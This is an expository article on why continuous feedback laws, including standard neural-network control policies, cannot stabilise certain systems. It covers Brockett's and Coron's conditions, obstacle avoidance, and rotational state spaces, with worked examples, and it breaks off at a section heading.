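# Continuous neural-network control policies and discontinuous feedback laws: the topological obstruction and its consequences at critical points

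## Feedback laws, continuous networks and the choice between left and right

In control theory, a feedback law is a rule that sets a machine's command based on its current state. For example, an autopilot may steer harder the further an aircraft has drifted off course. In machine learning such a rule is called a policy, and engineers now often train a neural network to serve as one. A standard network computes a continuous function, so it gives nearly the same command in nearby states. This can be a defect when a vehicle must pass an obstacle on one side or the other. The vehicle may need opposite commands at two neighbouring positions, but a continuous rule must also give every command in between, including the one for driving straight on. Between 1980 and 1983, control theorists proved the first general theorems about tasks with no continuous solution. The theorems depend only on continuity,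 so they apply to any continuous network, regardless of its training data or method.

The state x is the list of numbers that, together with future commands, determines what the machine will do next. For a car, it might hold position, heading and speed. The command u is what the controller chooses, such as the steering angle. The motion obeys a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, u), where f describes the physics. A feedback law k sets u = k(x), which gives dx/dt = f(x, k(x)). This is called the closed loop, the system together with the policy that drives it. Such a law is memoryless because it depends on neither the past nor the time.

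An equilibrium is a state at which the closed loop stays at rest. The target should be an equilibrium, but this is not enough, because a pencil balanced on its tip is also at equilibrium and falls when disturbed. Sontag (1999), in the survey *Stability and Stabilization*, also requires that states starting near the target stay near it and converge to it. A target with both properties is asymptotically stable, and it is globally asymptotically stable if every starting state converges to it. The basin of attraction is the set of starting states that converge to the target.

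### Why a standard network cannot jump

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer applies an affine map, which multiplies the input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector, and then applies a fixed function of one number, the activation, to each entry of the result. Two common activations are ReLU, which returns max(0, s) for an input s, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Affine maps and both activations are continuous, and so is any chain of continuous functions. Training can therefore change the shape of the network's function, but it cannot introduce a jump as long as the weights are finite.

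The weights also limit how steep the function can get. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. A matrix stretches a vector by at most a factor equal to its largest singular value, called its spectral norm. ReLU and tanh have slopes between 0 and 1, so they never increase the distance between two inputs. These factors multiply when the layers are applied in sequence, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on L. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) presents this result for networks of this kind.

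The bound is often loose. Two ReLU units can compute |s| as max(0, s) + max(0, −s). Each of the two weight matrices has norm √2, so their product gives a bound of 2, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1 because the two units are never active together. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) likewise attributes the looseness to the product ignoring that the activation slopes stay between 0 and 1.

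A network with Lipschitz constant L needs a band of states at least 2/L wide to change its command from −1 to +1. With L = 100, the band can be as narrow as 0.02. Larger weights can narrow it further, but never to zero. Only an additional step after the network, such as picking the highest-scoring command from a list, can make the command jump.

Engineers still have good reasons to want continuity. Sensors measure the state x with some error e, so the law receives x + e, and if the law has Lipschitz constant L, the command is off by at most L times the size of e. Sontag argues more generally that under a continuous law, the system behaves nearly as intended when the error is small, and remains stable if the error is small compared with the distance to the target. He names avoiding chattering, or rapid switching between opposing commands, as one of the main reasons the field has concentrated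 on continuous feedback. Sudden reversals also strain motors and gears. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) calls jumps in the feedback undesirable in practice, and adds an auxiliary variable that follows the jumping signal smoothly, so that the actuators receive a continuous command.

### A point on a circle

A control task with only one state variable can be impossible for every continuous feedback law. In one such task, a point moves on a circle, and θ is its angle measured counterclockwise from a target at θ = 0. The command u sets the point's angular velocity, dθ/dt = u, and may take any value between −1 and 1 radian per second. De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, use this task to test reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and reward.

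Under the quickest law, a point at an angle θ between 0 and π turns clockwise at full speed, u = −1, and reaches the target after θ seconds. From an angle between −π and 0, it turns counterclockwise at full speed, u = +1. At θ = π, opposite the target, both routes take π seconds.

The value function V gives the least time to the target from each start. Here V(θ) = |θ| for angles from −π to π. Going round the circle from the target, V rises with slope 1 to its peak at the opposite point, then falls with slope −1. The quickest command makes V fall fastest, so its sign is opposite to the slope of V and changes at the peak.

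The quickest law also changes sign at the target, but that jump is harmless because a designer can replace it with a ramp, say u = −10θ within a tenth of a radian of the target. The point then approaches the target smoothly and takes slightly longer to arrive. A ramp at the opposite point does cause a problem, as explained below.

Ties between routes are common in optimal control, but they occur in only a small part of the state space. On a sphere, only the point diametrically opposite the target has tied shortest paths to it, and on an endless cylinder the ties occur along the line opposite the target. *Generic uniqueness and conjugate points for optimal control problems* (Bressan, Mazzola and Nguyen, 2025) proves a general result for problems with a fixed time horizon, dynamics linear in the command and a suitably convex running cost. For all but exceptional choices of the final cost, the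 starts with two or more optimal trajectories lie on surfaces one dimension lower than the state space, together with a set of special points of still lower dimension. In a two-dimensional state space, these are curves and isolated points. The value function is continuously differentiable on an open set that comes arbitrarily close to every state. An optimal law in such a problem is thus well behaved nearly everywhere, and any jumps lie in a set that a random start will almost surely miss.

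The value function can be differentiable even where several commands are tied for optimal. *Optimality conditions and local regularity of the value function* (2017) gives an example, a minimum-time problem in the plane in which (−1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are all optimal from the same start. A tie therefore does not by itself show that an optimal law must jump. On the circle, an optimal law must jump at the opposite point, because only +1 and −1 are optimal there and each is the sole optimal command on its own side.

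A slower law would still need the jump. Suppose that k is continuous on the circle and makes θ = 0 asymptotically stable. Then some angle a just counterclockwise of the target has k(a) < 0. Otherwise k would be zero or positive on a short arc beside the target, and a point that started there could reach 0 only by leaving the neighbourhood and going all the way round, which would contradict stability. For the same reason, some angle −b just clockwise of the target has k(−b) > 0. The counterclockwise arc from a to 2π − b, which is the same place as −b, avoids the target, and k changes continuously from negative to positive along it. By the intermediate value theorem, k is zero somewhere on this arc. At that angle u = 0, so a point that starts there stays there.

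A stuck equilibrium is an equilibrium other than the target that the closed loop must have because the feedback law is continuous. *Feedback control of quantum state reduction* (2004) states that a continuous vector field on the circle with a stable fixed point must also have an unstable one. More layers, more data or a better reward can move the stuck equilibrium but cannot remove it.

Asymptotic stability requires the target to be stable as well as attracting, and on the circle a continuous law can make the target attract every start without making it stable. The law u = (1 − cos θ)/2 is continuous, never negative, and zero only at the target, so it turns the point counterclockwise from every other position and every start converges. But a point nudged slightly past the target travels almost the whole circle to get back, so the target is not stable. Few engineers would accept such a law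 for an antenna or a spacecraft.

In the best case, a stuck equilibrium keeps only one starting point from converging to the target. Under the law u = −sin θ, the point stays still at 0 and at π, and converges to the target from every other start. Control theorists call this almost-global convergence, because the exceptions have zero volume. Near π, though, the command is weak and the point moves slowly. A steeper law, u = −L sin θ cut off at ±1, moves it away faster. From a start one millionth of a radian away from π, the first quarter turn takes 14.5 seconds with L = 1, 2.6 seconds with L = 10 and 1.65 seconds with L = 100, compared with 1.57 seconds for the quickest law. A point that starts exactly at π stays there for every L. A steeper law also amplifies sensor errors more, and with L = 100 an error of 0.01 can produce a command error of 1.

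The theorem does not guarantee the best case. The target's basin is an open arc that ends on each side at an equilibrium where the system gets stuck, and a poorly shaped law can leave a long stretch of the circle outside it. Trained policies also do not always put the equilibrium opposite the target. *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* (Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar, 2026) shows that all eleven of its circle policies that passed a stability test have a second fixed point, in one case 2.696 radians from the target, about 26 degrees short of the opposite side, although every randomly drawn start converged.

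The proof requires k to be continuous on the circle, so whether it applies to a continuous network depends on how the angle is encoded. If the input is a single number between −π and π, it jumps at the opposite point, and the network's command can jump there too. De Priester and colleagues instead give their policy the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), which change smoothly all the way round, so the theorem applies to a continuous network with those inputs.

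### From the circle to the road

De Priester and colleagues describe a vehicle on a road that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. It moves forward at constant speed, dx/dt = 1, while the policy sets its sideways velocity, dy/dt = u, again between −1 and 1. Suppose that a continuous policy, with some Lipschitz constant L, steers the vehicle left of the obstacle from one starting position and right of it from another. As the starting position moves continuously from the first to the second, the sideways position at which the vehicle draws level with the obstacle's front also changes continuously, from a value left of the obstacle to a value right of it. It must therefore take every value in between, including every position along the front face.

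This is worse than on the circle, where a single starting point could be the only one that fails, because here the starting points that fail fill a strip. The distance between two runs of the closed loop that start close together grows by a factor of at most e^(LT) in T seconds, so a strip that spreads over a face of width w on arrival must be at least w·e^(−LT) wide at the start. For a face half a metre wide and one second away, the strip is at least 3.4 millimetres wide if L = 5, and at least 0.02 millimetres wide if L = 10.

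Random tests will seldom find such a strip. Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained continuous policies to drive a simulated car round an obstacle in the middle of the road. The policies steered left from the left side and right from the right side, but near the centre they interpolated between the two and went straight on. The starting positions that failed covered less than a centimetre, a tiny fraction of those possible, and Zou and colleagues think this is why earlier studies overlooked the problem. They also ran a continuous policy on a real mobile robot at 0.3 metres per second. The robot got round the obstacle when it started from either side but hit it when it started from the middle.

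Networks that predict whole trajectories show the same fault. In *Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts* (2018), a quadcopter's optimal path switches from passing above a spherical obstacle to passing below it as the starting position shifts along one axis. For a starting position near the switch, a single standard network predicted a path that violated the obstacle constraint.

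On the road, unlike on the circle, a continuous policy is possible if it passes on the left from every start. Vehicles on the right-hand side then take a detour, which may be acceptable, but the policy works only if they all have room to cross over in time.

### Stalling, colliding and chattering

How a continuous feedback law fails depends on whether the system can stop. The vehicle with constant forward speed cannot stop, so it drives straight into the obstacle. Sontag gives the example of a dog trying to reach a motionless cat on the far side of a rectangular obstacle. The dog must go left or right, and somewhere two neighbouring positions require different choices. Under a continuous law, the dog could end up standing in front of the obstacle for ever, at an equilibrium like the point on the circle.

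A discontinuous law avoids both of these failures, but it can chatter when the sensors are noisy. De Priester and colleagues explain how this happens to a vehicle that steers left when it is left of a dividing line and right when it is right of it. If the vehicle is slightly left of the line but the sensor places it slightly right, it steers right, back towards the line. Once it crosses, an error in the other direction sends it back. If the errors keep placing the vehicle on the wrong side, the turns cancel and it follows the line into the obstacle. Arbitrarily small errors can cause this if the vehicle is close enough to the line. A very steep continuous law is hardly safer once the errors are larger than the width of the region where it changes from left to right.

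These problems arise near states that de Priester and colleagues call critical points. A critical point has starting points arbitrarily close to it from which the policy sends the system in opposing directions. On the circle, θ = π is a critical point of both the quickest law and u = −sin θ. On the road, the critical points lie along the dividing line in front of the obstacle.

In mathematics, "critical point" also means a point where the gradient of a function is zero. Work on obstacle avoidance often uses the term this way. *Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* (2022), for example, counts saddle points among the spurious critical points of a navigation function, an artificial landscape that slopes down to the target and rises around obstacles. The two meanings only partly overlap. The function 1 − cos θ has zero gradient at π, where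 neighbouring starts move apart, but also at the target, where they come together. The quickest law's value function |θ| has a crease at π and so no gradient there, yet the law sends neighbouring starts on either side of π in opposite directions.

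## The first impossibility theorems, 1980 to 1983, and their refinements

The point moves on a circle, which closes on itself, and the vehicle moves on a road with an obstacle in it. In open space, without such features, every controllable linear system has a continuous stabilising law, a classical result that Coron (2001) recalls in *On the stabilization of some nonlinear control systems*. A linear system has the form dx/dt = Ax + Bu with fixed matrices A and B, and it is controllable if some command signal takes it from any given state to any other. The stabilising law can itself be linear. For a trolley on a rail, with position x₁, velocity x₂ and commanded acceleration u, the law u = −x₁ − 2x₂ brings the trolley to rest at x₁ = 0 from any starting position and velocity.

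For nonlinear systems the same expectation was a conjecture until 1983. In *Discovering engineering (im)possibilities with geometry and topology*, Kvalheim (2023) states the conjecture as the claim that a reasonably strong form of controllability implies that a smooth law can stabilise a point. According to Coron, Sussmann had already refuted the global version in 1979, with a controllable system that no continuous law stabilises from every start. In 1983 Brockett refuted the local version, in which the law only has to work for starts near the target. Controllability is not enough in either case because, as Liberzon (2003) explains in *Systems Not Stabilizable*, there may be no continuous way to patch together the control laws that steer each state to the target.

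### A gap between the good commands

Sontag and Sussmann (1980), in *Remarks on continuous feedback*, proved that a continuous law cannot in general stabilise a controllable system, even in ordinary Euclidean space and even if nobody asks for an optimal law. Sontag's later survey has an example with one state variable and one command:

dx/dt = x[(u − 1)² − (x − 1)][(u + 1)² + (x − 2)]

A command u is good at x if it moves the state towards the target, x = 0. Because the product of the two square brackets is multiplied by x, a command is good exactly when the brackets have opposite signs. In a plane with x running to the right and u running upwards, the bracket with (u − 1)² is negative inside a parabola that opens to the right, with its tip at x = 1, u = 1. The bracket with (u + 1)² is negative inside a parabola that opens to the left, with its tip at x = 2, u = −1. The parabolas do not overlap,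 so apart from the line x = 0, the good pairs of state and command are those inside one parabola or the other.

A feedback law u = k(x) is a curve across this plane, and it must stay inside the good region at every x other than 0. At x = 1 only the lower parabola is available, so k(1) lies between −2 and 0. At x = 2 only the upper one is available, so k(2) lies between 0 and 2. Between x = 1 and x = 2 both parabolas contain good commands, but those in the lower one are all negative and those in the upper one are all positive. A continuous curve therefore has to cross u = 0 somewhere in that interval. The velocity there is x(2 − x)(x − 1), which is positive, so the state moves away from the target.

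For example, at x = 1.5, u = −1 and u = +1 both give a velocity of −2.625, while their average, u = 0, gives +0.375. A feedback law with a single jump solves the problem by setting u = −1 for x < 1.5 and u = +1 for x ≥ 1.5.

Continuity does much more damage here than on the circle, where a good law failed from only one starting point. The velocity is negative at x = 1, positive where the curve crosses u = 0, and negative again at x = 2, so there is an equilibrium on each side of the crossing. A state on a line cannot go around an equilibrium, so every start from x = 2 upwards fails.

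Sontag also describes systems with smooth f for which every stabilising law has infinitely many jumps, spaced ever more closely towards the target. Other systems have a continuous law for each bounded range of starting states but no single continuous law that works from every starting state. In the second case, a continuous law is enough for a machine that stays within a known bounded range.

Sontag and Sussmann also showed that some controllable systems cannot be stabilized by any continuous law, even one with memory, whose command depends on the past as well as the present. A continuous recurrent neural network is such a law, because it carries a hidden state from one moment to the next. Making a continuous network recurrent may therefore help on a particular task, but it does not solve the problem in general. When the state and the command are each a single number, as in the example above,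 Sontag and Sussmann proved that continuous feedback with memory can always stabilize a controllable system.

### Brockett's condition and its proof

Checking every possible curve is feasible in one dimension but not in six. Brockett found a test that needs only the physics f, not a candidate law. Suppose f is continuous, f(0, 0) = 0, and some continuous law k with k(0) = 0 makes the origin asymptotically stable. Then for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every vector p shorter than δ equals f(x, u) for some state x and command u that are both smaller than ε. Near its target, the machine must therefore be able to produce every sufficiently small rate of change of its state, although it may need a different state for each one.

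In one dimension, the argument from the circle is enough, because the closed-loop velocity F(x) = f(x, k(x)) changes sign across the target and so takes every small value nearby. Brockett's own proof extends this to n dimensions with a Lyapunov function V. This energy-like function of the state is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and strictly decreasing along every motion of the closed loop. Theorems of Massera and Kurzweil guarantee that a smooth V exists whenever the target is asymptotically stable.

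Let B be the set of states with V ≤ c, where c is small enough for B to lie as close to the target as desired. The velocity F points inwards on the boundary of B because V decreases. The boundary is closed and bounded, so V falls there at some minimum rate m > 0, and the gradient of V has some maximum length M. Subtracting a constant vector p from the velocity changes the rate at which V falls by at most M times the length of p. If p is shorter than m/M, the velocity F − p still points inwards everywhere on the boundary, so a state that starts in B and moves with this velocity never leaves.

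For any short time h, the altered motion therefore carries B continuously into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of a ball into itself has at least one fixed point. B need not be a ball, but the theorem can still be applied because the original closed loop carries every point of some ball containing B into B. So some state in B is back where it started after time h, and its average velocity over that time is zero. As h shrinks to zero, these states have a limit point in B, and by continuity the velocity F − p is zero there, so f(x, k(x)) = p. Since p was any sufficiently short vector and B can be arbitrarily small, this proves the condition.

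Sontag also sketches another proof, which uses the degree of F. In the plane, this is the number of full counterclockwise turns that the arrow F(x) makes as x goes once counterclockwise round a small circle centred on the target. In n dimensions, it is the number of times, counted with sign, that the arrow's direction covers the sphere of all directions. Continuously deforming the field does not change its degree as long as the field never vanishes on the circle, and a field with nonzero degree must vanish somewhere inside.

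The field −x, which points straight at the target, has degree 1 in the plane and (−1)ⁿ in n dimensions. The closed-loop field F of a stabilised system can be deformed into −x by replacing the velocity at each state x with the displacement, suitably scaled, from x to the system's state s seconds later. For tiny s this displacement points along F(x). For large s the system has nearly reached the target, so the displacement is nearly −x. It is never zero in between, because V keeps decreasing and the system therefore cannot return to its starting state. So F also has degree (−1)ⁿ. Subtracting a small vector p does not change the degree, so F − p vanishes somewhere inside, and Brockett's condition follows. The argument proves more than Brockett's condition, because it also determines the exact degree.

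Brockett assumed a continuously differentiable closed loop. In 1989, Zabczyk weakened this assumption to a continuous closed loop with a unique trajectory from each initial state. This covers ReLU and tanh networks when f is Lipschitz. Orsi, Praly and Mareels removed the uniqueness requirement in *Necessary conditions for stability and attractivity of continuous systems* (2003). They also point out that Krasnosel'skii and Zabreiko had published a result close to Brockett's in Russian in 1975.

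### A shopping cart that cannot park

Sontag's main illustration is a shopping cart with two fixed back wheels and a front castor. The point midway between the back wheels is at (x₁, x₂), and the cart faces in direction θ. One command, u₁, drives it forwards or backwards, and the other, u₂, turns it:

dx₁/dt = u₁ cos θ, dx₂/dt = u₁ sin θ, dθ/dt = u₂

The target is the origin with θ = 0. Brockett's condition fails for the small vector p = (0, ε, 0), a slow sideways slide without turning. Near the target cos θ is not zero, so dx₁/dt = 0 requires u₁ = 0, which makes dx₂/dt zero too. The cart therefore cannot produce p, so no continuous memoryless law can park it stably at the target.

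Over all headings, f takes every value, since a cart facing along the x₂ axis can move in that direction. It misses some values only when the headings are restricted to those near the final one. The cart can still reach a spot beside it by turning, driving and turning back, as in parallel parking. If it starts one metre to the side of the target, it can turn clockwise or counterclockwise first, and a feedback law has to switch between the two somewhere. Sontag calls such barriers "virtual obstacles" because they come from the equations of motion and not from anything in the cart's way.

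A change of coordinates turns the cart into a system known as the nonholonomic integrator or Brockett's example:

dx₁/dt = u₁, dx₂/dt = u₂, dx₃/dt = x₁u₂ − x₂u₁

The system cannot produce the vector (0, 0, ε) at any state, because the first two zeros force both commands to be zero. It is still controllable, because moving (x₁, x₂) around a closed loop changes x₃ by twice the enclosed area. One trip around a unit square raises x₃ by 2 if it is counterclockwise and lowers it by 2 if it is clockwise.

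An obvious continuous law, u₁ = −x₁ and u₂ = −x₂, drives the first two coordinates to zero, but the two terms in dx₃/dt cancel, so x₃ keeps its initial value. The system converges to (0, 0, x₃), and the equilibria fill a line through the target.

The same calculation rules out continuous stabilisation for a large class of machines. Suppose the motion is dx/dt = G(x)u, so the machine stands still when all commands are zero, and there are fewer commands than state variables. Sontag shows that Brockett's condition fails if the columns of the matrix G are linearly independent at the target. Without independence, a continuous stabilising law can exist. The system dx₁/dt = x₁u, dx₂/dt = x₂u has one command and two state variables, but its single column vanishes at the target, and the law u = −(x₁² + x₂²) stabilises it.

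Coron applies the test to a spacecraft turned by thrusters, whose state consists of three attitude angles and three angular velocities. When the spacecraft is not rotating, its angular acceleration comes from the thrusters alone. Two independent thruster torques can then produce only accelerations that lie in a plane, so Brockett's condition fails. The spacecraft is still controllable for suitable thruster directions and mass distributions. A third independent torque removes the obstruction, and a continuous stabilising law then exists.

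Brockett's theorem also extends to many policies with memory. Let h be the memory, with dh/dt = g(x, h) and u = k(x, h), where g and k are continuous. The pair (x, h) is the state of a larger system whose closed loop is memoryless. If that pair settles stably at (0, 0), the theorem gives, for each small p, a pair at which f(x, k(x, h)) = p and g(x, h) = 0. The values of f alone must therefore cover a neighbourhood of zero. So a continuous recurrent network whose memory comes to rest along with the cart cannot park it either, at least if the network updates fast enough for this continuous-time description to hold. The argument does not cover a memory that never comes to rest, such as an internal oscillator used as a clock.

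### A system that passes the test and still fails

Brockett's condition is necessary but not sufficient. Sontag's counterexample comes from restricting how the shopping cart may move. The cart first turns until it is tangent to the circle that passes through its position and touches the x₁ axis at the origin. After that it may move only along this circle, forwards or backwards. With the position written as a complex number z = x₁ + ix₂, the motion is

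dz/dt = z²u

where u is a real number. Every start can reach the target. For a constant command the solution is 1/z(t) = 1/z(0) − ut. From any start with x₁ > 0, u = −1 brings z to zero and its distance from the target shrinks all the way. From any start with x₁ < 0, u = +1 does the same. On the line x₁ = 0 both commands work.

The system passes Brockett's test. Given a small complex number p, pick a small positive u and let z be a square root of p/u. Then z²u = p, and z is small if p is small compared with u.

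A continuous stabilising law k could be zero only at the target, because the system stands still when u = 0. The plane without the target is connected, so k would have the same sign throughout it. As z goes once round the target, the angle of z² changes by two full turns, and so does the angle of the velocity z²k. The velocity therefore has degree 2. Asymptotic stability in the plane requires degree 1, so no continuous law can stabilise the system, even locally.

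Another proof uses no topology beyond the intermediate value theorem. Since z² = 1 at both z = 1 and z = −1, a positive command moves the state to the right at both points. A stabilising law k therefore needs k(1) < 0 and k(−1) > 0. If k is continuous, it must be zero somewhere along any path from 1 to −1 that avoids the origin, and a state starting there stays there. The same argument works at any distance from the origin, so every circle around the origin, however small, has an equilibrium on its upper half and another on its lower half. *The Stabilization Problem* similarly concludes that each circle along which the cart moves has an equilibrium besides the target.

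### Sharper tests, from Coron to 2026

In 1990 Coron devised a test based on counting turns that, like Brockett's, does not require a candidate law. It uses the set Σ of all pairs (x, u) near (0, 0) for which f(x, u) is not zero. In a planar system, the test counts how many turns f makes along each closed loop in Σ. If a continuous law k stabilises the target, the pairs (x, k(x)) for x on a small circle form a loop with exactly one turn. So if no loop, and no sum or difference of loops, gives a total of one, no such law exists. In n dimensions, closed surfaces of dimension n − 1 replace the loops. In the notation of homology, the branch of topology that formalises these counts, the necessary condition for n > 1 is f∗(Hₙ₋₁(Σ)) = Hₙ₋₁(ℝⁿ∖{0}).

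For dz/dt = z²u, a loop in Σ must avoid both z = 0 and u = 0, so u keeps the same sign along it and the velocity turns around zero twice as many times as z does. The velocity's number of turns is therefore always even and can't equal one, so the system fails Coron's test. Kvalheim (2023), in *Relationships Between Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilizability*, recounts that Coron proved his condition strictly stronger than Brockett's, though Brockett's can be simpler to check.

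Coron's condition is not sufficient either. Christopherson and Jafari (2026), in *A Refinement in Čech Cohomology of Coron's Necessary Condition*, repeat his example:

dx₁/dt = x₃²(x₁ − x₂), dx₂/dt = x₃²(x₂ − x₃), dx₃/dt = u

It passes the test, but no continuous law stabilises it. When x₃ = 0 and u = 0, nothing moves, so a stabilising k cannot be zero on the plane x₃ = 0 except at the origin. It therefore has one sign on the rest of that plane. If that sign is positive, x₃ can cross zero upwards but not downwards. If the state then starts with x₃ > 0 and x₂ < 0, x₃ never becomes negative, so dx₂/dt is never positive and x₂ never gets closer to zero. If k is negative on the plane, starts with x₃ < 0 and x₂ > 0 fail in the same way. Counting turns does not reveal this, because the obstruction lies in the order in which the state may visit different regions.

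Christopherson and Jafari try to close such gaps by strengthening Coron's condition. By their theorem, if a continuous law stabilises the system, then Σ, with its outer boundary included, must have the same cohomology as a sphere of dimension n − 1. Cohomology, like homology, describes the pieces and holes of a shape. The theorem is false as stated, and the one-dimensional system dx/dt = u(x² − u²) is a counterexample. With u = −x/2 it becomes dx/dt = −3x³/8, which is asymptotically stable. But the lines u = 0, u = x and u = −x cut the plane of pairs (x, u) into six pieces on which f is not zero, whereas a sphere of dimension 0 is two points.

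The error lies in a lemma about retracts. A retract is a part of a space that the whole space can be mapped onto continuously, with every point of the part staying fixed. Christopherson and Jafari infer that the whole space can then shrink continuously onto that part. But a single point on a circle is a retract of the circle, and the circle cannot shrink continuously to that point without leaving the circle. The attempted refinement therefore cannot be used as a test, and Coron's condition is unaffected.

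Another line of work replaces the target point with a larger set, such as a walking robot's repeating gait. In 2022, Kvalheim and Koditschek extended Brockett's condition to every compact set with a nonzero Euler characteristic, on any smooth state space. For a shape made of triangles, the Euler characteristic is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. It is 1 for a point or a solid ball, 2 for the surface of a ball, and 0 for a circle or a torus. Kvalheim and Koditschek also let the small vector p vary with the state, which makes the condition harder to satisfy.

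Kvalheim (2022), in *Obstructions to asymptotic stabilization*, then proved a result that does not depend on the Euler characteristic. If two velocity fields both make the same compact set asymptotically stable, then close to that set, but outside it, one field can deform continuously into the other without ever being zero. Any field known to stabilise the set can therefore serve as a test, whether or not the machine can produce it. If no closed-loop field the machine can produce deforms into the known field in this way, no continuous law stabilises the set.

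Kvalheim's example is a Möbius band with its centre circle as the target. The field that points at the centre circle stabilises it. The controlled system can only move back and forth along a direction that rotates once, relative to the band, during each trip round. A curve at a small fixed distance from the centre circle closes up only after two trips. The controlled direction makes two turns along this curve, while the field that points at the centre circle makes none, so one cannot be deformed into the other. The earlier tests are inconclusive here because a circle has Euler characteristic 0.

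The homotopy theorem also cannot always tell whether a closed orbit is stable. If two fields run round the orbit in the same direction, they can be deformed into each other near it whether or not either makes it stable. Passing the general form of Coron's condition does not always imply passing the general form of Brockett's, although Coron's looks stronger. In his 2023 comparison, Kvalheim considers a machine in the plane that must always move at speed 1. It passes Coron's condition because it can point in every direction, but fails Brockett's because it cannot move slowly. He proves that the implication does hold if the available commands form a vector space at each state, the state space is orientable (unlike the Möbius band) and the target's Euler characteristic is not zero.

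### What remains possible

Coron, Praly and Teel (1995) describe two ways around these theorems. The law can jump, or it can be continuous and vary periodically with time. Both work for the shopping cart, but a jump helps only if the machine uses the command from one side or the other. Ryan (2002), in *Asymptotic Behaviour of Feedback Controlled Systems and the Ubiquity of the Brockett-Krasnosel'skiĭ-Zabreĭko Property*, considered discontinuous laws that at a jump also allow all the commands between the two sides, a common way to model very fast chattering. With these laws, f must still cover a neighbourhood of zero for systems in which the velocity depends linearly on the command, and for somewhat more general systems.

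Dropping the stability requirement and keeping only convergence helps less in Euclidean space than on the circle, where the law u = (1 − cos θ)/2 brings every starting point to the target. Orsi and colleagues proved that in Euclidean space, a continuous law that brings every starting point to the target must still satisfy Brockett's condition. The closed-loop velocity must also point in every direction somewhere on every sphere around the target.

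Brockett's theorem concerns exact convergence to a point, but engineers often need only to get close. For some systems even approximate convergence is impossible. Ryan showed that f must cover a neighbourhood of zero if a law makes a closed ball asymptotically stable, or attracts every start to some bounded region. The nonholonomic integrator fails this requirement, so no continuous memoryless law can bring all its starts into any bounded region. The shopping cart meets the requirement, because the cart can produce any constant velocity once it has the right heading. Kvalheim's 2023 comparison rules out stable balls for the cart too, using a p that always points sideways to the cart's current heading.

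Among smooth, compact, connected targets without edges, his argument rules out everything except circles and tori for either system. Circles seem achievable. In his slides, Kvalheim announced a theorem with Anthony Bloch that, for a broad class of systems including both of these, a continuous law can stabilise any periodic orbit it can create. A cart that cannot stop stably at its target could therefore keep moving round a small closed orbit nearby. For the integrator, though, Ryan's result means that such an orbit cannot attract trajectories from every starting point.

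In other systems approximation works well. Sontag's example dx/dt = x + u³ has a continuous stabilising law, u = −∛(2x), which turns it into dx/dt = −x. That law is infinitely steep at the target, x = 0. A law u = k(x) with Lipschitz constant L and k(0) = 0 gives a command of size at most L|x|, and the cube of that command is smaller than |x| when x is close to zero, so it cannot cancel the term x. Under u = −Lx the state settles at a distance of L^(−3/2) from the target, which is about 0.03 for L = 10 and 0.001 for L = 100. A standard network with finite weights therefore cannot stabilise this system exactly, but a steep enough one can hold it arbitrarily close to the target.

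## Obstacles and rotations: obstructions from the shape of the state space

Brockett's condition concerns only a small neighbourhood of the target. A machine that can move freely in every direction always meets it, because if dx/dt = u and u may be any vector, then f(x, u) = u takes every value. The point on the circle could move freely both ways, yet no continuous law brought it stably to the target from every start. The shape of the whole state space caused this obstruction, which also arises for robots among obstacles and for anything that rotates.

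### The shape of a basin of attraction

Under a continuous feedback law, the basin of attraction of an asymptotically stable point is diffeomorphic to Euclidean space, meaning that a smooth map with a smooth inverse carries one onto the other. Sontag attributes this theorem to Milnor.

The target's basin of attraction has the same topology as Euclidean space. Around the target there is a small, possibly deformed ball that no motion leaves, and every motion starting in the basin eventually enters it. Running the closed loop backwards for t seconds expands this ball into the set of all states that reach it within t seconds. That set is still a deformed ball, because distinct motions never merge or cross. As t grows, these sets fill the basin, and a union of such growing balls has the topology of Euclidean space. With a ReLU network the closed loop may have kinks, so the deformation is continuous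 but may not be smooth, and the arguments below need only continuity.

Every closed curve in the basin can therefore shrink to a point without leaving the basin, because each point of the curve follows its own motion to the target. The circle cannot shrink to a point within itself, so it cannot be a basin. *On topological properties of closed attractors* (2025) gives the same reason why no continuous feedback can stabilise a pendulum upright from every starting state.

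In a plane with a hole, a curve around the hole cannot shrink to a point without crossing it. So if a room has a free-standing pillar, no continuous policy can make the whole free floor the basin of attraction of a robot's target position. A pillar that touches the wall does not create this obstruction, because the remaining floor is a deformed disc. For a drone, a post that stands on the floor creates no obstruction if the drone can fly over it, because the free space is a deformed ball. A post that reaches the ceiling or an obstacle that hangs in mid-air does create one.

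The orientations of a rigid body form a three-dimensional space, the set of rotation matrices SO(3). A full turn about one axis traces a closed curve in this space that cannot be continuously shrunk to a point. Therefore, even with thrusters for every axis, a spacecraft has no continuous feedback law that stabilises one attitude from every starting state.

Bhat and Bernstein (2000), in *A topological obstruction to continuous global stabilization of rotational motion*, extended the result to machines whose state includes velocities. If a continuous law made one resting orientation globally asymptotically stable, a body released at rest from any orientation would move to that target, along a path that varied continuously with the starting orientation. The space of orientations would then contract to a single point, which is impossible for a compact manifold without boundary, such as a circle,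 a sphere or SO(3). The theorem covers pendulums, spinning tops, spacecraft with reaction wheels and, loosely speaking, every machine with a rotational degree of freedom.

The argument needs stability as well as convergence. Under the earlier circle law u = (1 − cos θ)/2, a trajectory that starts just past the target takes a long time to return. This time grows without bound as the starting point approaches the target, so the contraction is discontinuous at the target.

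Bhat and Bernstein point out that adding continuous memory to the controller does not remove the obstruction, because the same contraction follows if the memory always starts at the same value. A recurrent network whose memory settles along with the machine therefore fails too. Letting the control law depend on time does not remove the obstruction either, provided the target is equally stable at all times, because the contraction can still be built from motions that all start at the same moment. In this respect the global obstruction is harder to escape than Brockett's, which a time-varying law can avoid.

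### Counting the equilibria

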